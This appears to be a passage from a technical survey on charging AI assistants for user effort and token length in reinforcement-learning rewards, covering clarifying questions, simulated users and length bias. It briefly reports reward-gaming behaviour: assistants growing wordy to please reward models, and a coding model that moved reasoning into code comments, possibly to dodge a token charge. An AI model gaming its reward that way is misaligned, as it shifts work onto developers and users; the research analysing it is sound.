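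In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) similarly use a full bug report as a stand-in for what the user knows. They rewrite the report to leave out details and treat a question as answerable if the original contains the answer. "Share the stack trace" is typically answerable, while "What is the middleware execution order?" typically isn't. They acknowledge that real users may know less or more than the report. A newcomer might not know what a stack trace is, while a developer who maintains the program could probably explain the middleware.

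CLARITI is a small model trained to ask questions before a separate coding agent starts work. A quarter of its reward was for answerability, and the rest was for avoiding redundant questions, avoiding generic ones and targeting the kinds of information that had helped most in earlier tests. With CLARITI's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs, about the same as with GPT-5's (35.6%), but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When CLARITI was trained without the answerability reward, the agent fixed only 24.4%, close to the 22.4% it fixed with no questions.

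The answerability scores don't fit well with this result, which otherwise seems to strongly support rewarding questions that people can answer. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34% in that run, and most of CLARITI's questions were unanswerable by its designers' own measure. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had a higher share, 38%, but led to just 24.2% of bugs fixed, though it also asked half as many questions. The reward clearly changed what the model asked, but the answerable share alone can't explain the gain.

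Another problem with simulated users is that the model playing the user has far more knowledge than the user would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares the next messages of real and simulated users at the same point in real conversations. One GPT-based simulator objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, and much less when the assistant disagreed with the user's stated opinion. It even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) therefore builds explicit knowledge limits into its simulated users instead of only telling a model to play a role. Without such limits, a simulator may rate a question as easy because the answer is obvious to the model. UserVille reduces this risk by tying its low-effort class to a written description, but the simulator must still judge whether an answer outside the description would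 take the user extra work.

Simulators may also be too forthcoming. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they tend to volunteer all the relevant details at the start, which leaves the agent little to ask about. Zhang and colleagues instructed their simulated customers to reveal details only when asked. On a smaller set of tasks, they also tried the benchmark's original instructions, which made customers less guarded. With no question limit, GPT-6-Astra's average attention cost fell from 3.1 units per session to 1.7 under those instructions. Zhang and colleagues say neither kind of customer is known to be more realistic, so a charge tuned on one could be badly wrong for the other.

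### The questions that were never asked

The user-attention cost adds up the questions an agent asked, so it is zero for an agent that asks nothing. The average value score also covers only the questions the user received, so neither measure accounts for questions the agent didn't ask.

For the online store, Zhang and colleagues started from complete shopping goals and hid most of each one, so that the agent saw only a request like "Find me milks & creams." The simulated shopper held the rest, an average of 7.1 requirements, such as dietary needs, package size and a price limit. Elicitation recall is the share of these hidden requirements that the shopper reveals during the session. Even with no limit on questions, it averaged 31.1%, or about 2.2 of the 7.1. The agents sent only 1.3 messages with questions per session, which was far too few for this task, and any charge for questions would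 push them to ask even less.

Measuring recall also revealed a fault in an agent that Zhang and colleagues designed to ask better questions. Before sending a question, the agent checked a memory of the user's earlier answers and blocked the question if it seemed unnecessary. On the shopping task, its questions scored slightly higher for value than those of a comparable agent without the check, but its recall was 2.9 points lower when both asked equally often. For example, when a product page listed the available waist sizes, the agent treated the shopper's size as known. Of the questions it blocked, 94.7% were about hidden requirements, as were 93.6% of those it approved, so the check was no better than chance at identifying the questions the shopper needed to be asked. When Zhang and colleagues required the agent to give specific grounds for each block, recall rose from 27.9% to 33.2% on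 three models, and the task score from 40.0 to 45.2.

Some other researchers also measure omissions. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), on web agents that learn a user's preferences over many tasks, reports a "missed valuable rate" alongside the share of questions that turned out to be useless. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question users before a long research job and counted how many of the user's hidden intentions it uncovered. Their reward also scores questions by content. A single relevant question earns up to 3 points, and the maximum drops to 2.5 for two questions in one message and to 2 for more. When each is sent on its own, the first repeated question scores −3 and the next −7. Irrelevant questions also lose points.

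These penalties raised the share of hidden intentions that the model's questions covered from 15.8% to 27.5%, and the share of questions that matched one from 12.7% to 36.4%. In PPP's coefficient test, by contrast, penalties for poor questions also removed most of the good ones. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues' model had to ask a fixed number of questions, nine in the main tests, so it could avoid the penalties only by asking better ones, whereas PPP's agent could also avoid them by asking none.

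## Measuring what the user reads and types

To charge for reading and typing, a designer has to decide how much effort a word takes. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eleven costs that people face in making themselves understood. The speaker bears the costs of formulating a message (working out what to say and how) and producing it, which takes more effort when typing than when talking. The addressee bears the costs of receiving and understanding it. The two share the other seven, which include waiting, changing speakers and repairing misunderstandings.

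People trade these kinds of effort against each other. A writer who formulates a message more carefully leaves fewer mistakes to repair, and correcting your own mistake takes fewer words and turns than having the other person correct it. Where changing speakers is slow, as in letters and email, people try to do more in each turn. With an AI assistant, the only human effort is the user's. The user has to formulate and type messages, read and understand the replies, and often notice that something needs repairing.

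### Weighing typing against reading

Imai and colleagues turn these ideas into a single number:

cost = user tokens + 0.5 × assistant tokens

The reward has no separate term for repairs, because the user's correction and the assistant's new answer already add to the token count. Assistant tokens get a lower weight than user tokens because people usually read faster than they write.

People read much more than twice as fast as they type. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. For typing, Imai and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Karat, Halverson, Horn and Karat, whose participants composed their own text at about 19 words per minute. Larson and Mowatt (2003) note in *Speech error correction* that the same participants copied text at 32.5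 words per minute. Reading is about 12.5 times as fast as composing (238 / 19). If effort means time, a token the user reads should have about 0.08 times the weight of one they type, and a weight of 0.5 is about six times too high.

The typing figure is old, and people may have become faster since. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, had 181 people write short messages on ordinary keyboards. They composed at 38 to 50 words per minute, depending on the kind of message, which would make the ratio about 5 or 6 to 1. But that speed is measured from the first keypress to the last, so it leaves out the time spent thinking of something to write. Including the pauses between messages, which averaged 7 to 11 seconds, lowers the speed to roughly 20 to 28 words per minute, close to the 1999 figure. The messages were also easy, such as asking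 a friend about dinner. Explaining to an assistant what a program should do probably takes more thought per word.

To check whether their choice of weight mattered, Imai and colleagues ranked sessions by quality minus cost, with assistant tokens weighted from 0.5 to 2.0, and found that the rankings stayed similar. They also tried counting user tokens alone, which amounts to a weight of zero. Across all their ways of counting, any two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.70, but some of that agreement was guaranteed because every ranking included the same quality scores. In three of their four tasks, the default ranking was nearly identical to one that counted assistant tokens alone (0.96), because assistants write much more than users.

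A rough weight may be good enough for ranking finished sessions. The value matters more in training, because it affects which kind of effort the assistant learns to save. At a weight of 0.5, showing the user two fewer tokens raises the reward as much as saving the user from typing one.

### One task in seconds

Suppose a user wants a farewell speech for a colleague. In conversation A, the assistant asks about the colleague and then writes a speech that the user accepts. In conversation B, it writes a speech immediately, and the user asks for changes and accepts the second version. The table assumes that a token is three quarters of a word and that the user composes at 19 words per minute and reads everything, at 238 words per minute.

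| | A: asks first | B: drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens typed | 160 | 60 |
| Tokens read | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost with assistant tokens at 0.5 | 360 | 560 |
| Seconds typing | 379 | 142 |
| Seconds reading | 76 | 189 |
| Total seconds | 455 | 331 |

A's weighted count is 36% lower than B's, but A takes 37% longer. An assistant would therefore learn to ask questions if trained on the weighted count, but to draft if trained on seconds.

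Which conversation is quicker depends on how fast the user types. Someone who composes at 48 words per minute finishes A in 226 seconds and B in 245, so asking first is now slightly quicker. The two take equally long at about 40 words per minute, a speed that many office workers reach but many other people don't. No single weight is right for everyone, so a designer who knows how fast a particular user types could reasonably choose a weight to match.

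### Phones, dictation, skimming and code

Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020), in *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, asked 28 people to compose short sentences on a phone, each linking three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. Typing a sentence took 29.2 seconds, including 5.3 before the person started to enter it. Dictating took 20.8 seconds, including 11.0 before the person started. Dictation saved 29% of the time on this task, compared with 45% when people copied a sentence. It therefore makes entering a sentence faster but leaves most of the work of formulating it, and people seem to do more of that work in advance when they have to speak.

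A weight based on input speeds from one decade can be quite wrong in the next. Dictation, for example, used to be slower than typing. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, new users of 1999 dictation software composed at about 8 words per minute, counting the time spent correcting its errors.

Skimming shortens reading time. To account for it, it makes more sense to estimate how much of the text a user reads than to assume a higher speed, because Brysbaert found no evidence for different reading "gears", apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. If the user in conversation B reads only half the words, reading takes 95 seconds instead of 189. A listener can't skim so easily. People read aloud at 183 words per minute, and a voice assistant speaking at that pace would need over four minutes for the 750 words in B.

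These estimates are least accurate for code. A user may copy a long program without reading it, or spend an hour on a single line. Pasted text also causes errors. Pasting a 500-token error message takes a few seconds, but a formula that counts it as typing at 19 words per minute adds almost 20 minutes. A designer who can tell pasted text from typed text should count the two separately.

### Collaborative Theory of Mind

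Zeng and colleagues combined a charge for turns, typing and reading with their hidden loop of drafting, predicting the user's reply and revising. In each round, their assistant writes a short plan and then chooses whether to ask a question, enter this loop or submit the last draft it showed. After each draft, fixed rules check the predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong", and the assistant revises only if they find one. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the assistant corrects its own mistake instead of leaving the correction to the user.

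Zeng and colleagues also train the assistant to predict the simulated user's replies to every draft. The simulated user replies to the draft it sees, and after the conversation they ask it how it would have replied to each discarded draft. During training, the overlap in wording between predicted and actual replies (on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 14 to 44 for coding and from 12 to 20 for mathematics.

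The effort penalty is

effort = 0.5 × n/N + 0.1 × min(1, u/U) + 0.4 × min(1, a/A)

where n is the number of user messages, u is the number of tokens in them and a is the number of assistant tokens the user sees. N, U and A are maximums that put the three parts on the same scale.

| Task | N (messages) | U (user tokens) | A (assistant tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 332 | 1,024 |
| Coding | 6 | 2,000 | 600 |
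| Writing | 6 | 2,000 | 900 |

A writing conversation with 5 user messages, 150 user tokens and 1,000 visible assistant tokens has an effort score of about 0.82, the sum of 0.417 for the messages, 0.0075 for the user tokens and 0.4 for the assistant tokens. Multiplying by the penalty weight of 0.01 gives a deduction of about 0.008 from a reward in which a perfect document earns 1.

The min functions do the clipping, which stops one very long conversation from dominating but also means that text beyond the maximum adds no further penalty. In the example, the assistant could show the user 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 and the penalty would be the same. This is a practical problem for writing, where the maximum is 900 tokens and the trained assistant showed an average of 960 per conversation. Zeng and colleagues describe the token maximums as per-turn budgets but divide the whole conversation's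 tokens by them, which may be why conversations reach them so easily.

The formula also counts reading a token as more effort than typing one. Below the maximums, each assistant token in a writing conversation adds 0.4/900 to effort and each user token adds 0.1/2,000, so a token the user reads adds about 9 times as much as one the user types. The ratio is 13 for coding and 1.3 for mathematics. Based on the time each takes, a typed token should add about 12 times as much as a read one.

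The charge for messages corrects much of this when replies are short. In writing conversations, the user's replies averaged 22 tokens. Composing one at 19 words per minute takes 53 seconds, as long as reading 280 tokens. The formula charges as much for that reply as for showing the user 190 tokens, which is fairly close. But a 200-token reply takes nearly 8 minutes to compose, and the formula charges only as much for it as for showing 210 tokens. An assistant is therefore charged hardly more for requesting one long explanation than for requesting a yes or no.

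### Separating the penalty from the predictions

Zeng and colleagues trained four versions of the assistant. All four drafted, predicted and revised, but only two were trained on their predictions, and only two had the effort penalty. The table shows how many times the user replied after the opening request and how many assistant tokens the user saw.

| Training | Coding: user replies | Coding: tokens shown | Writing: user replies | Writing: tokens shown |
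|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 3.29 | 550 | 4.79 | 1,168 |
| With effort penalty | 2.78 | 571 | 4.69 | 1,198 |
| With prediction training | 2.98 | 527 | 5.00 | 1,396 |
| With both | 2.57 | 460 | 3.89 | 960 |

Zeng and colleagues report that adding reply-prediction training to the penalty reduced the number of user replies by 8% on coding and 17% on writing. Compared with prediction training alone, adding the penalty reduced replies by 14% on coding and 22% on writing.

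On coding, each method also helped on its own. The penalty reduced replies by 16%, and prediction training by 9%. On writing, they worked only together. The penalty alone reduced replies by just 2%, and prediction training alone raised them by 4%, to the maximum in every conversation. This may be because the assistant learns more from each reply about the document the user wants, so without a penalty it has no reason to stop early. The penalty gives it a reason, but if its predictions are poor, it still can't tell when its draft is good enough.

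The clipping may also explain why the penalty alone didn't shorten the text in writing conversations. With the version trained on task success, the user already saw 1,168 tokens on average, well above the maximum of 900, so slightly shortening a typical conversation would not have reduced the penalty. In mathematics conversations, where the average was far below the maximum, the penalty alone halved the text from 581 tokens to 290.

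The mathematics results for user replies are less clear. Zeng and colleagues averaged replies only over conversations in which the user replied at least once, and found that the version with both needed 2.24 replies and the one trained on success alone needed 2.42. But most mathematics conversations ended with the first answer. Averaged over all conversations, the figures are 0.78 and 0.73, a difference well within sampling error. Averaging only over conversations with replies leaves out those in which the assistant saved the user the most effort by getting the answer right the first time.

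Low counts called for caution because they can accompany poor work. An untrained assistant ended every writing conversation after one draft of about 259 tokens. It had by far the lowest interaction cost but also the worst documents, which scored 13.7 against 19.1 for the version with both.

Each version was also trained only once per task, and the 8% saving on coding is less than two standard errors from zero. The 17% saving on writing is much more certain, at least for this simulated user.

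### Keystrokes and time

Counting the text a user sends leaves out what they typed and deleted. In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, people who composed a message pressed backspace 0.11 to 0.15 times for every character they kept, compared with 0.04 times when they copied one. Each backspace usually deletes a character the user had typed, so composing took at least 22% more keystrokes than there were characters in the finished message.

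Other features let users send more text than they type. In *ChaI-TeA*, Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues (2024) tested language models that suggest how to finish a user's message to a chatbot. They measured the share of characters that users wouldn't have to type, minus one keystroke for each suggestion accepted. With three suggestions after each word, the models saved about 31% on average on one collection of conversations, assuming that users accept every suggestion that matches what they wrote. The measure doesn't count the effort of reading the suggestions, and for some users, reading them could easily take more effort than it saves. Goren and colleagues chose the measure because a computer can calculate it from old conversations, whereas measuring time or mental load would take a new study for every system.

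A keystroke-level model, a method from human-computer interaction research, estimates how long a practiced user needs for a task and doesn't require a new study. The model divides the task into small actions, such as pressing a key, moving a pointer, moving a hand between keyboard and mouse, and preparing mentally for the next step. It multiplies the number of each action by its usual duration and adds the results, plus any time spent waiting for the computer. Suppose an assistant asks whether to send an email. Typing "Yes, go ahead" takes 13 characters, or about 3 seconds at 48 words per minute. Clicking a "Send" button takes one pointer movement and one press. A keystroke-level model can estimate how much time the button saves, which a token count can't do because it leaves out the click.

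The mental-preparation step covers only routine pauses, not learning, understanding or solving a problem. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Task Completion* that the classic model describes skilled execution. They tested whether a language model could stand in for a human user. Six experienced programmers and several AI agents each did 84 tasks in text-based programs, such as file managers. Tasks that took people more keystrokes also tended to take the main agent more (rank correlation 0.77). Deletions made up 8.2% of people's keystrokes but only 0.9% of the agent's.

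Those results suggest that a simulated user's keystrokes could show which of two tasks takes more work, but would understate how much people correct themselves. However, the evidence comes from operating programs, not from conversations. A simulated chat user usually produces a finished message without typing it, so a designer would have to add deletions based on data from real people.

Time on task includes typing, thinking and everything else the user does. Vertanen and Kristensson had one participant who waited more than 30 minutes between two keypresses. They discarded messages with a pause of more than a minute, which makes sense for a typing test. In a conversation with an assistant, that rule would also discard data from a user who spends ten minutes checking whether an answer is right.

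### Asking people how hard it was

Questionnaires can measure effort that logs don't record. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks people to rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They then compare these aspects in pairs and pick the more important one from each pair. Their choices determine the weights for an overall score.

Users can finish a task faster without reporting a much lower workload. Foley and colleagues' participants composed sentences 29% faster by dictating than by typing, but their NASA-TLX ratings for the two methods differed significantly only on physical demand. Under a reward based on seconds, switching to dictation would register as a large saving, even though users reported little relief beyond the lower physical demand.

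General ratings of an assistant are a poor substitute for workload questions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six chatbots and told many of them that it was a better or worse model than it was. They also logged keystrokes, deletions, edits and idle time. After three tasks, changes in people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness, ease of use and intelligence were associated with whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not with how well they had done. People who thought they had a top model still rated it more highly than people who thought they had a weak one. In a task about inventing funny acronyms, people who had been told their model was better than it was also sent more and shorter messages, so even logged measures of effort partly depend on what users expect.

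Imai and colleagues found that, among sessions of similar quality, only one of six user ratings, overall satisfaction, was reliably lower when the session took more effort. Users' confidence in their work was higher in sessions that took more effort, perhaps because they had put more into it. An assistant trained to raise the confidence rating could learn to take up more of the user's time.

For training on simulated conversations, a measure also has to be available thousands of times without a person.

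| Measure | Available for simulated conversations? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or words, weighted by estimated time | Yes | Training signal |
| Keystroke-level estimate | Yes, if the simulation includes buttons and other controls | Training signal |
| Logged keystrokes, deletions and edits | No | Check, and data for improving the estimates |
| Time on task | No | Check, and data for improving the estimates |
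| Workload questionnaire | Only as a model's guess | Check |

A designer could combine the two kinds by recording how long real users take, fitting a model that predicts those times from the transcript, and training on its predictions. That would at least replace a guessed weight with a measured one. The predictions would be least reliable for new kinds of messages the assistant learns to write during training, so the designer would have to keep collecting data from people.

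### What token counts leave out

Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their count doesn't directly measure attention, frustration or the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. For many tasks, judging correctness may be most of the effort.

A user can spend a long time on a decision and type almost nothing. An assistant that helps with a mortgage might ask, "Fixed or variable rate?" The user can spend an evening on arithmetic and then answer with one word. If the assistant instead wrote 400 tokens comparing the two for this user's income and plans, the user would spend 76 more seconds reading and might save an hour, but every formula based on tokens would count the explanation as a loss.

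Token counts also don't measure the work of checking an answer. "The deadline is March 14" takes only a few tokens to read, with or without a link to the official page. Without the link, a careful user has to find the page, and a trusting user may miss the deadline if the date is wrong. A source, or a line showing how the assistant got a figure, adds little reading and can save much more work.

Long conversations also require the user to remember things. Someone revising a contract has to keep track of which clauses the assistant has changed and which earlier requests it has dropped. If the assistant shows only the changed clauses, the token count is low, but the user has to piece together the current version from memory or by scrolling back.

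Counting tokens doesn't measure the added frustration of having to repeat a correction. Telling an assistant not to use bullet points takes no more typing the third time than the first, but most people would find it far more irritating. A designer could use a language model to find repeated corrections in a transcript and penalize them more, but would need people's ratings to decide how much more.

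Finally, charging for visible tokens can train an assistant to write text that is shorter but harder to understand. Clark and Brennan treat reception and understanding as separate costs, because some words and ideas are difficult in any medium. "This endpoint is idempotent" takes a few tokens. "If the payment page freezes, you can press the button again without being charged twice" takes about three times as many, but a shop owner can understand it without looking anything up.

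## Charging for the assistant's tokens

Designers charge for the assistant's tokens to save users reading time and operators money. The charge also counteracts wordiness, which the rest of the training tends to encourage.

### Why assistants grow wordy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same request. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and then train the assistant to score well on it. People tend to choose the longer reply, so the reward model scores longer replies higher and the assistant learns to write more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two 2024 papers on this. Singhal and colleagues found that preferred replies in the training data were disproportionately long, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF turned a slight skew in the data into a much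 larger one.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that much of the apparent progress came from length. Singhal and colleagues reproduced most of RLHF's improvement by rewarding a model only for length. Language models used as judges also favor longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval, an automated chatbot benchmark, for length, its agreement with rankings based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The automated judge had probably overvalued length even more than the voters did.

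The problem persists in recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a version of GRPO that rescales rewards within each group to discourage length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and quality improved as much or more, so the extra tokens had added little or no quality.

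Correcting the reward model itself is harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections often go too far. It aims for a reward model that ignores length only when two answers are equally correct, since a longer answer sometimes contains something the user needs.

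The training method can also add a bias toward long wrong answers. GRPO as first published divides each response's update by the response's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that writes and edits software, says its developers removed this division because of the bias.

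If a judge favors longer conversations, a token charge must outweigh that bias to encourage brevity. Suppose a judge scores conversations from 0 to 1 and adds 0.05 for every additional 1,000 tokens, whatever they contain. A charge of 0.00005 per token would only cancel the bias, and the assistant would still have no reason to be brief. A success score based on software tests or a known answer doesn't have this bias, but many conversation rewards combine such a score with a judge's.

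### CollabLLM's reward

CollabLLM, the assistant trained by Wu and colleagues, is an example of that combination. They score each candidate reply with what they call a multiturn-aware reward. After the reply, the assistant and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation for up to two more turns. Wu and colleagues run this continuation three times and average the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score is

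score = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

For code, task success is the share of tests the program passes. For math it is whether the final answer is right, and for documents it is how closely the text matches a reference article. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, based on how well the assistant engages with the user and asks relevant questions. The penalty weight λ is 0.0005 per token for code and math, and 0.0001 for documents.

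Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The table shows results with simulated users for the version with the highest interactivity scores. They trained this version with online direct preference optimization, which generates new replies during training and teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two. The last row applies the charge to the average token counts.

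| Before → after training | Documents | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per conversation | 2,490 → 2,000 | 1,590 → 1,310 | 3,400 → 2,370 |
| Task score (%) | 32.2 → 36.8 | 9.3 → 13.0 | 11.0 → 16.5 |
| Interactivity (%) | 46 → 92 | 22 → 52 | 44 → 60 |
| Token charge | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 1 → 1 |

Conversations became shorter and scores rose on all three tasks. The math result looks the most impressive, with 30% fewer tokens and about 50% more correct answers, but the accuracy gain is only 11 more problems solved out of 200 and could be chance.

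### What the cap does

At a weight of 0.0005, the charge reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Cutting a math conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,900 would save the user about a minute and a half of reading but leave the assistant's reward unchanged. Cutting one from 2,000 to 1,500 would raise the reward by 0.25, as much as raising the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points. The incentive to shorten is therefore strongest in fairly short conversations and disappears in the longest ones, where users have the most to gain.

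Wu and colleagues capped the charge to balance it with the other parts of the score. They chose a lower weight for documents because document lengths vary a lot and could easily reach the cap. At a weight of 0.0001, the charge reaches the cap at 10,000 tokens, far above the length of their average document conversation. But math kept the higher weight even though their math conversations were longer.

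The cap may not have completely removed the incentive to be brief. Some math conversations were presumably under 2,000 tokens, and during training the score covers only the conversation so far plus two simulated turns. Wu and colleagues' math training conversations averaged about five turns. If the 3,400 tokens were spread evenly over five replies, the score for the first reply would cover about 2,040 tokens, right at the cap, and the score for the third would cover all 3,400. As the formula is written, a math assistant could therefore gain from brevity mainly near the start of a conversation.

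Zeng and colleagues provide a clearer example of a charge that stopped working. As a baseline, they trained their starting model with the same reward as their main assistant but without its hidden loop of drafting and revising. On math, the token charge stops rising at 1,024 visible tokens, and the starting model already averaged 1,104 before training, so for a typical conversation the charge did nothing to limit further growth. After training, the average was 2,255. Accuracy also rose, from 69.1% to 74.1%, so some of the added text may have been useful working, which this assistant could only do in text visible to the user.

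### How much of the saving came from the charge

If the average math conversation stayed above the cap, something other than the charge probably caused much of the reduction in tokens. The instructions the model received may be one cause. Wu and colleagues also tested the untrained model with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions and consider how much the user has to read and type. Its math conversations averaged 2,900 tokens, so the prompt alone produced about half of the reduction.

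Another candidate is the interactivity score. An assistant that asks "Do you want the exact value or a decimal?" instead of writing out a full solution scores higher for interactivity and also writes less. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, the document assistant gained 0.46 from interactivity and only about 0.05 each from task success and the lower token charge. The lower token charge contributed the most on code, but even there it added 0.14, compared with 0.30 from interactivity.

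Wu and colleagues compared different rewards on the document task, but they added the token charge and the interactivity score at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Isolating the effect of the charge requires two training runs that differ only in the charge. Zeng and colleagues compared such runs for their combined charge on turns and text.

It is also unclear whose tokens CollabLLM's charge counts. Wu and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the tokens that users read and write, but the token counts they report cover only what the assistant generates. Counting the user's messages too would make a conversation reach the cap even sooner and give the assistant a small reason to avoid asking questions that need long answers.

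A public version of the method has the same ambiguity. verl's *Recipe* (2025), written for an open-source library for training language models, gives a weight of 1 to accuracy, 1 to interactivity and −0.0001 to "token_amount", but doesn't say which messages that measure includes. Its example trains on math with a fifth of the paper's token weight. At the recipe's weight, going from 3,400 tokens to 2,370 raises the reward by about 0.10, and a cap of 1 on the penalty would not matter below 10,000 tokens. The recipe's weaker penalty therefore gives the assistant an incentive to shorten long math conversations, while the paper's stronger one doesn't.

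### A charge without a cap

The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token the assistant writes, however many there are. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* on three tasks with simulated users. In one task, the assistant acts as a doctor and asks a patient about symptoms. The table shows the results of ordinary GRPO, which rewards the conversation as a whole.

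| Before → after training | Tokens per conversation | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math tutoring | 1,700 → 980 | 25.8 → 26.4 |
| Documents | 2,400 → 360 | 25.0 → 39.3 |
| Medical recommendation | 280 → 940 | 25.5 → 66.4 |

With the same charge on every task, document conversations shrank by 85% while medical ones more than tripled in length. Before training, the assistant playing the doctor had evidently said too little to reach a diagnosis, and a small charge per token didn't stop it from learning to say more. All the trained versions were trained with the charge, so the results don't show how much of each change the charge caused.

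Wang and colleagues give the weight as 0.000005 per token, but the combined scores they report imply a weight ten times as large, or 5 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. The difference can change which method looks better. On documents, GRPO scored 39.3 with 360 tokens, while a variant in which a language model divides the credit among the turns scored 42.5 with 1,060. Charging for tokens at the implied weight puts GRPO slightly ahead, 37.3 to 37.2, whereas the variant would lead by nearly 3 points at the stated weight.

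They also charge each reply for its own tokens instead of applying one total to the whole conversation. This shows the model which reply was too long. Combining this per-reply charge with GRPO, however, seems to bring back the weakness of scoring replies separately, because the corrections that an incomplete answer causes count against later replies.

### Hidden tokens

Nobody reads hidden tokens, so the case for charging for them depends on the user's waiting time and the operator's computing bill. Suppose an assistant generates 10,000 hidden tokens before it replies, at 100 tokens per second. The user waits 100 seconds, which costs them about 83 cents if their time is worth $30 an hour. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the price of Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, as $2.50 per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens cost 2.5 cents. Even in a faster mode at six times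 the price, they cost only 15 cents.

The wait matters far more than the computing bill when a user is watching, but it hardly matters when an agent works overnight, which leaves only the bill to consider. A single weight on hidden tokens can't be right for both cases, but a designer could use a high weight for tasks where someone is waiting and a low one for background work.

Cursor charged for both visible and hidden work when it trained Composer 2. It first adds up the agent's effort, x, as a weighted combination of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens that the tools return, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. (A turn here is a step in the agent's own work, not an exchange with the user.) Because the total includes what tools return, the agent loses reward for reading a long file as well as for writing one. The charge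 is then

charge = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q control how quickly the curve flattens. With q at 0, the charge is simply x. With q between 0 and 1, each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before, though the charge never stops rising. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 3 units of effort to 4 adds 0.47, while going from 99 to 100 adds 0.10.

Cursor's reason is that users notice extra effort more on easy tasks. Someone who asks for a variable to be renamed will mind ten unnecessary tool calls, but ten more hardly matter in a job that takes hundreds. Cursor reports that with such penalties the model learned efficient habits such as making several tool calls in parallel, which completes the same calls in fewer steps.

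Cursor also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when every attempt is equally correct. Without the division, a small weight λ has a small effect. The rewards of the two successful cover-letter conversations from the beginning are 0.075 above and below their average at λ = 0.1, and 0.0075 above and below it at λ = 0.01.

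During training, Cursor noticed that the model had started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor monitors for such habits and sometimes adds rewards to correct them, but it doesn't say what caused this habit. A charge that weighs thinking tokens more heavily than tool-call tokens could encourage it, because the model edits files through tool calls, so reasoning written in comments would incur a smaller charge. The developer would then have to read or delete the comments.

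### Choosing the shape of the charge

Some designers penalize length only near a limit. The code for the training library verl, in a copy hosted on Hugging Face, includes such a penalty for a training method called DAPO. The penalty is zero up to a set length, then rises linearly until the response reaches the maximum length. *Reward Function*, a page in the documentation for Swift, another training library, lists it as a ready-made option. It discourages very long responses but gives no incentive to shorten ordinary ones, which is almost the reverse of CollabLLM's penalty.

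Another option is to charge for length relative to other attempts at the same request. GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, so even a fixed charge per token compares conversations with each other. If each length is also divided by the group's average length, using 10% fewer tokens raises the reward by the same amount whether a request takes 400 tokens or 8,000. The disadvantage is that the average shifts as the model changes, so a shorter answer still gets a higher reward however short the answers have already become.

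The table shows what an assistant would gain from cutting 500 tokens under each shape. The settings are illustrative, and x is the length in thousands of tokens.

| Shape of the charge | From 1,000 to 500 tokens | From 3,400 to 2,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.00005 per token | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Capped: 0.0005 per token, at most 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Free up to 3,000 tokens, then rising to 1 at 4,000 | 0 | 0.40 |
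| Flattening curve: Cursor's formula with k = 1 and q = 0.5, times 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Relative: 0.1 × length / group average (1,000 or 3,400) | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Whatever the charge's shape, a designer must also decide whether it applies to failures. If every attempt in a group fails, the charge is the only difference between them, and GRPO teaches the model to fail more quickly, which on a hard problem means giving up sooner. Charging only correct answers avoids this, but without a cap, a long correct answer can score below a wrong one. At 0.00005 per token, this happens when a correct answer takes more than 20,000 tokens and so loses over 1 point. An agent working through a large program can easily generate that many.

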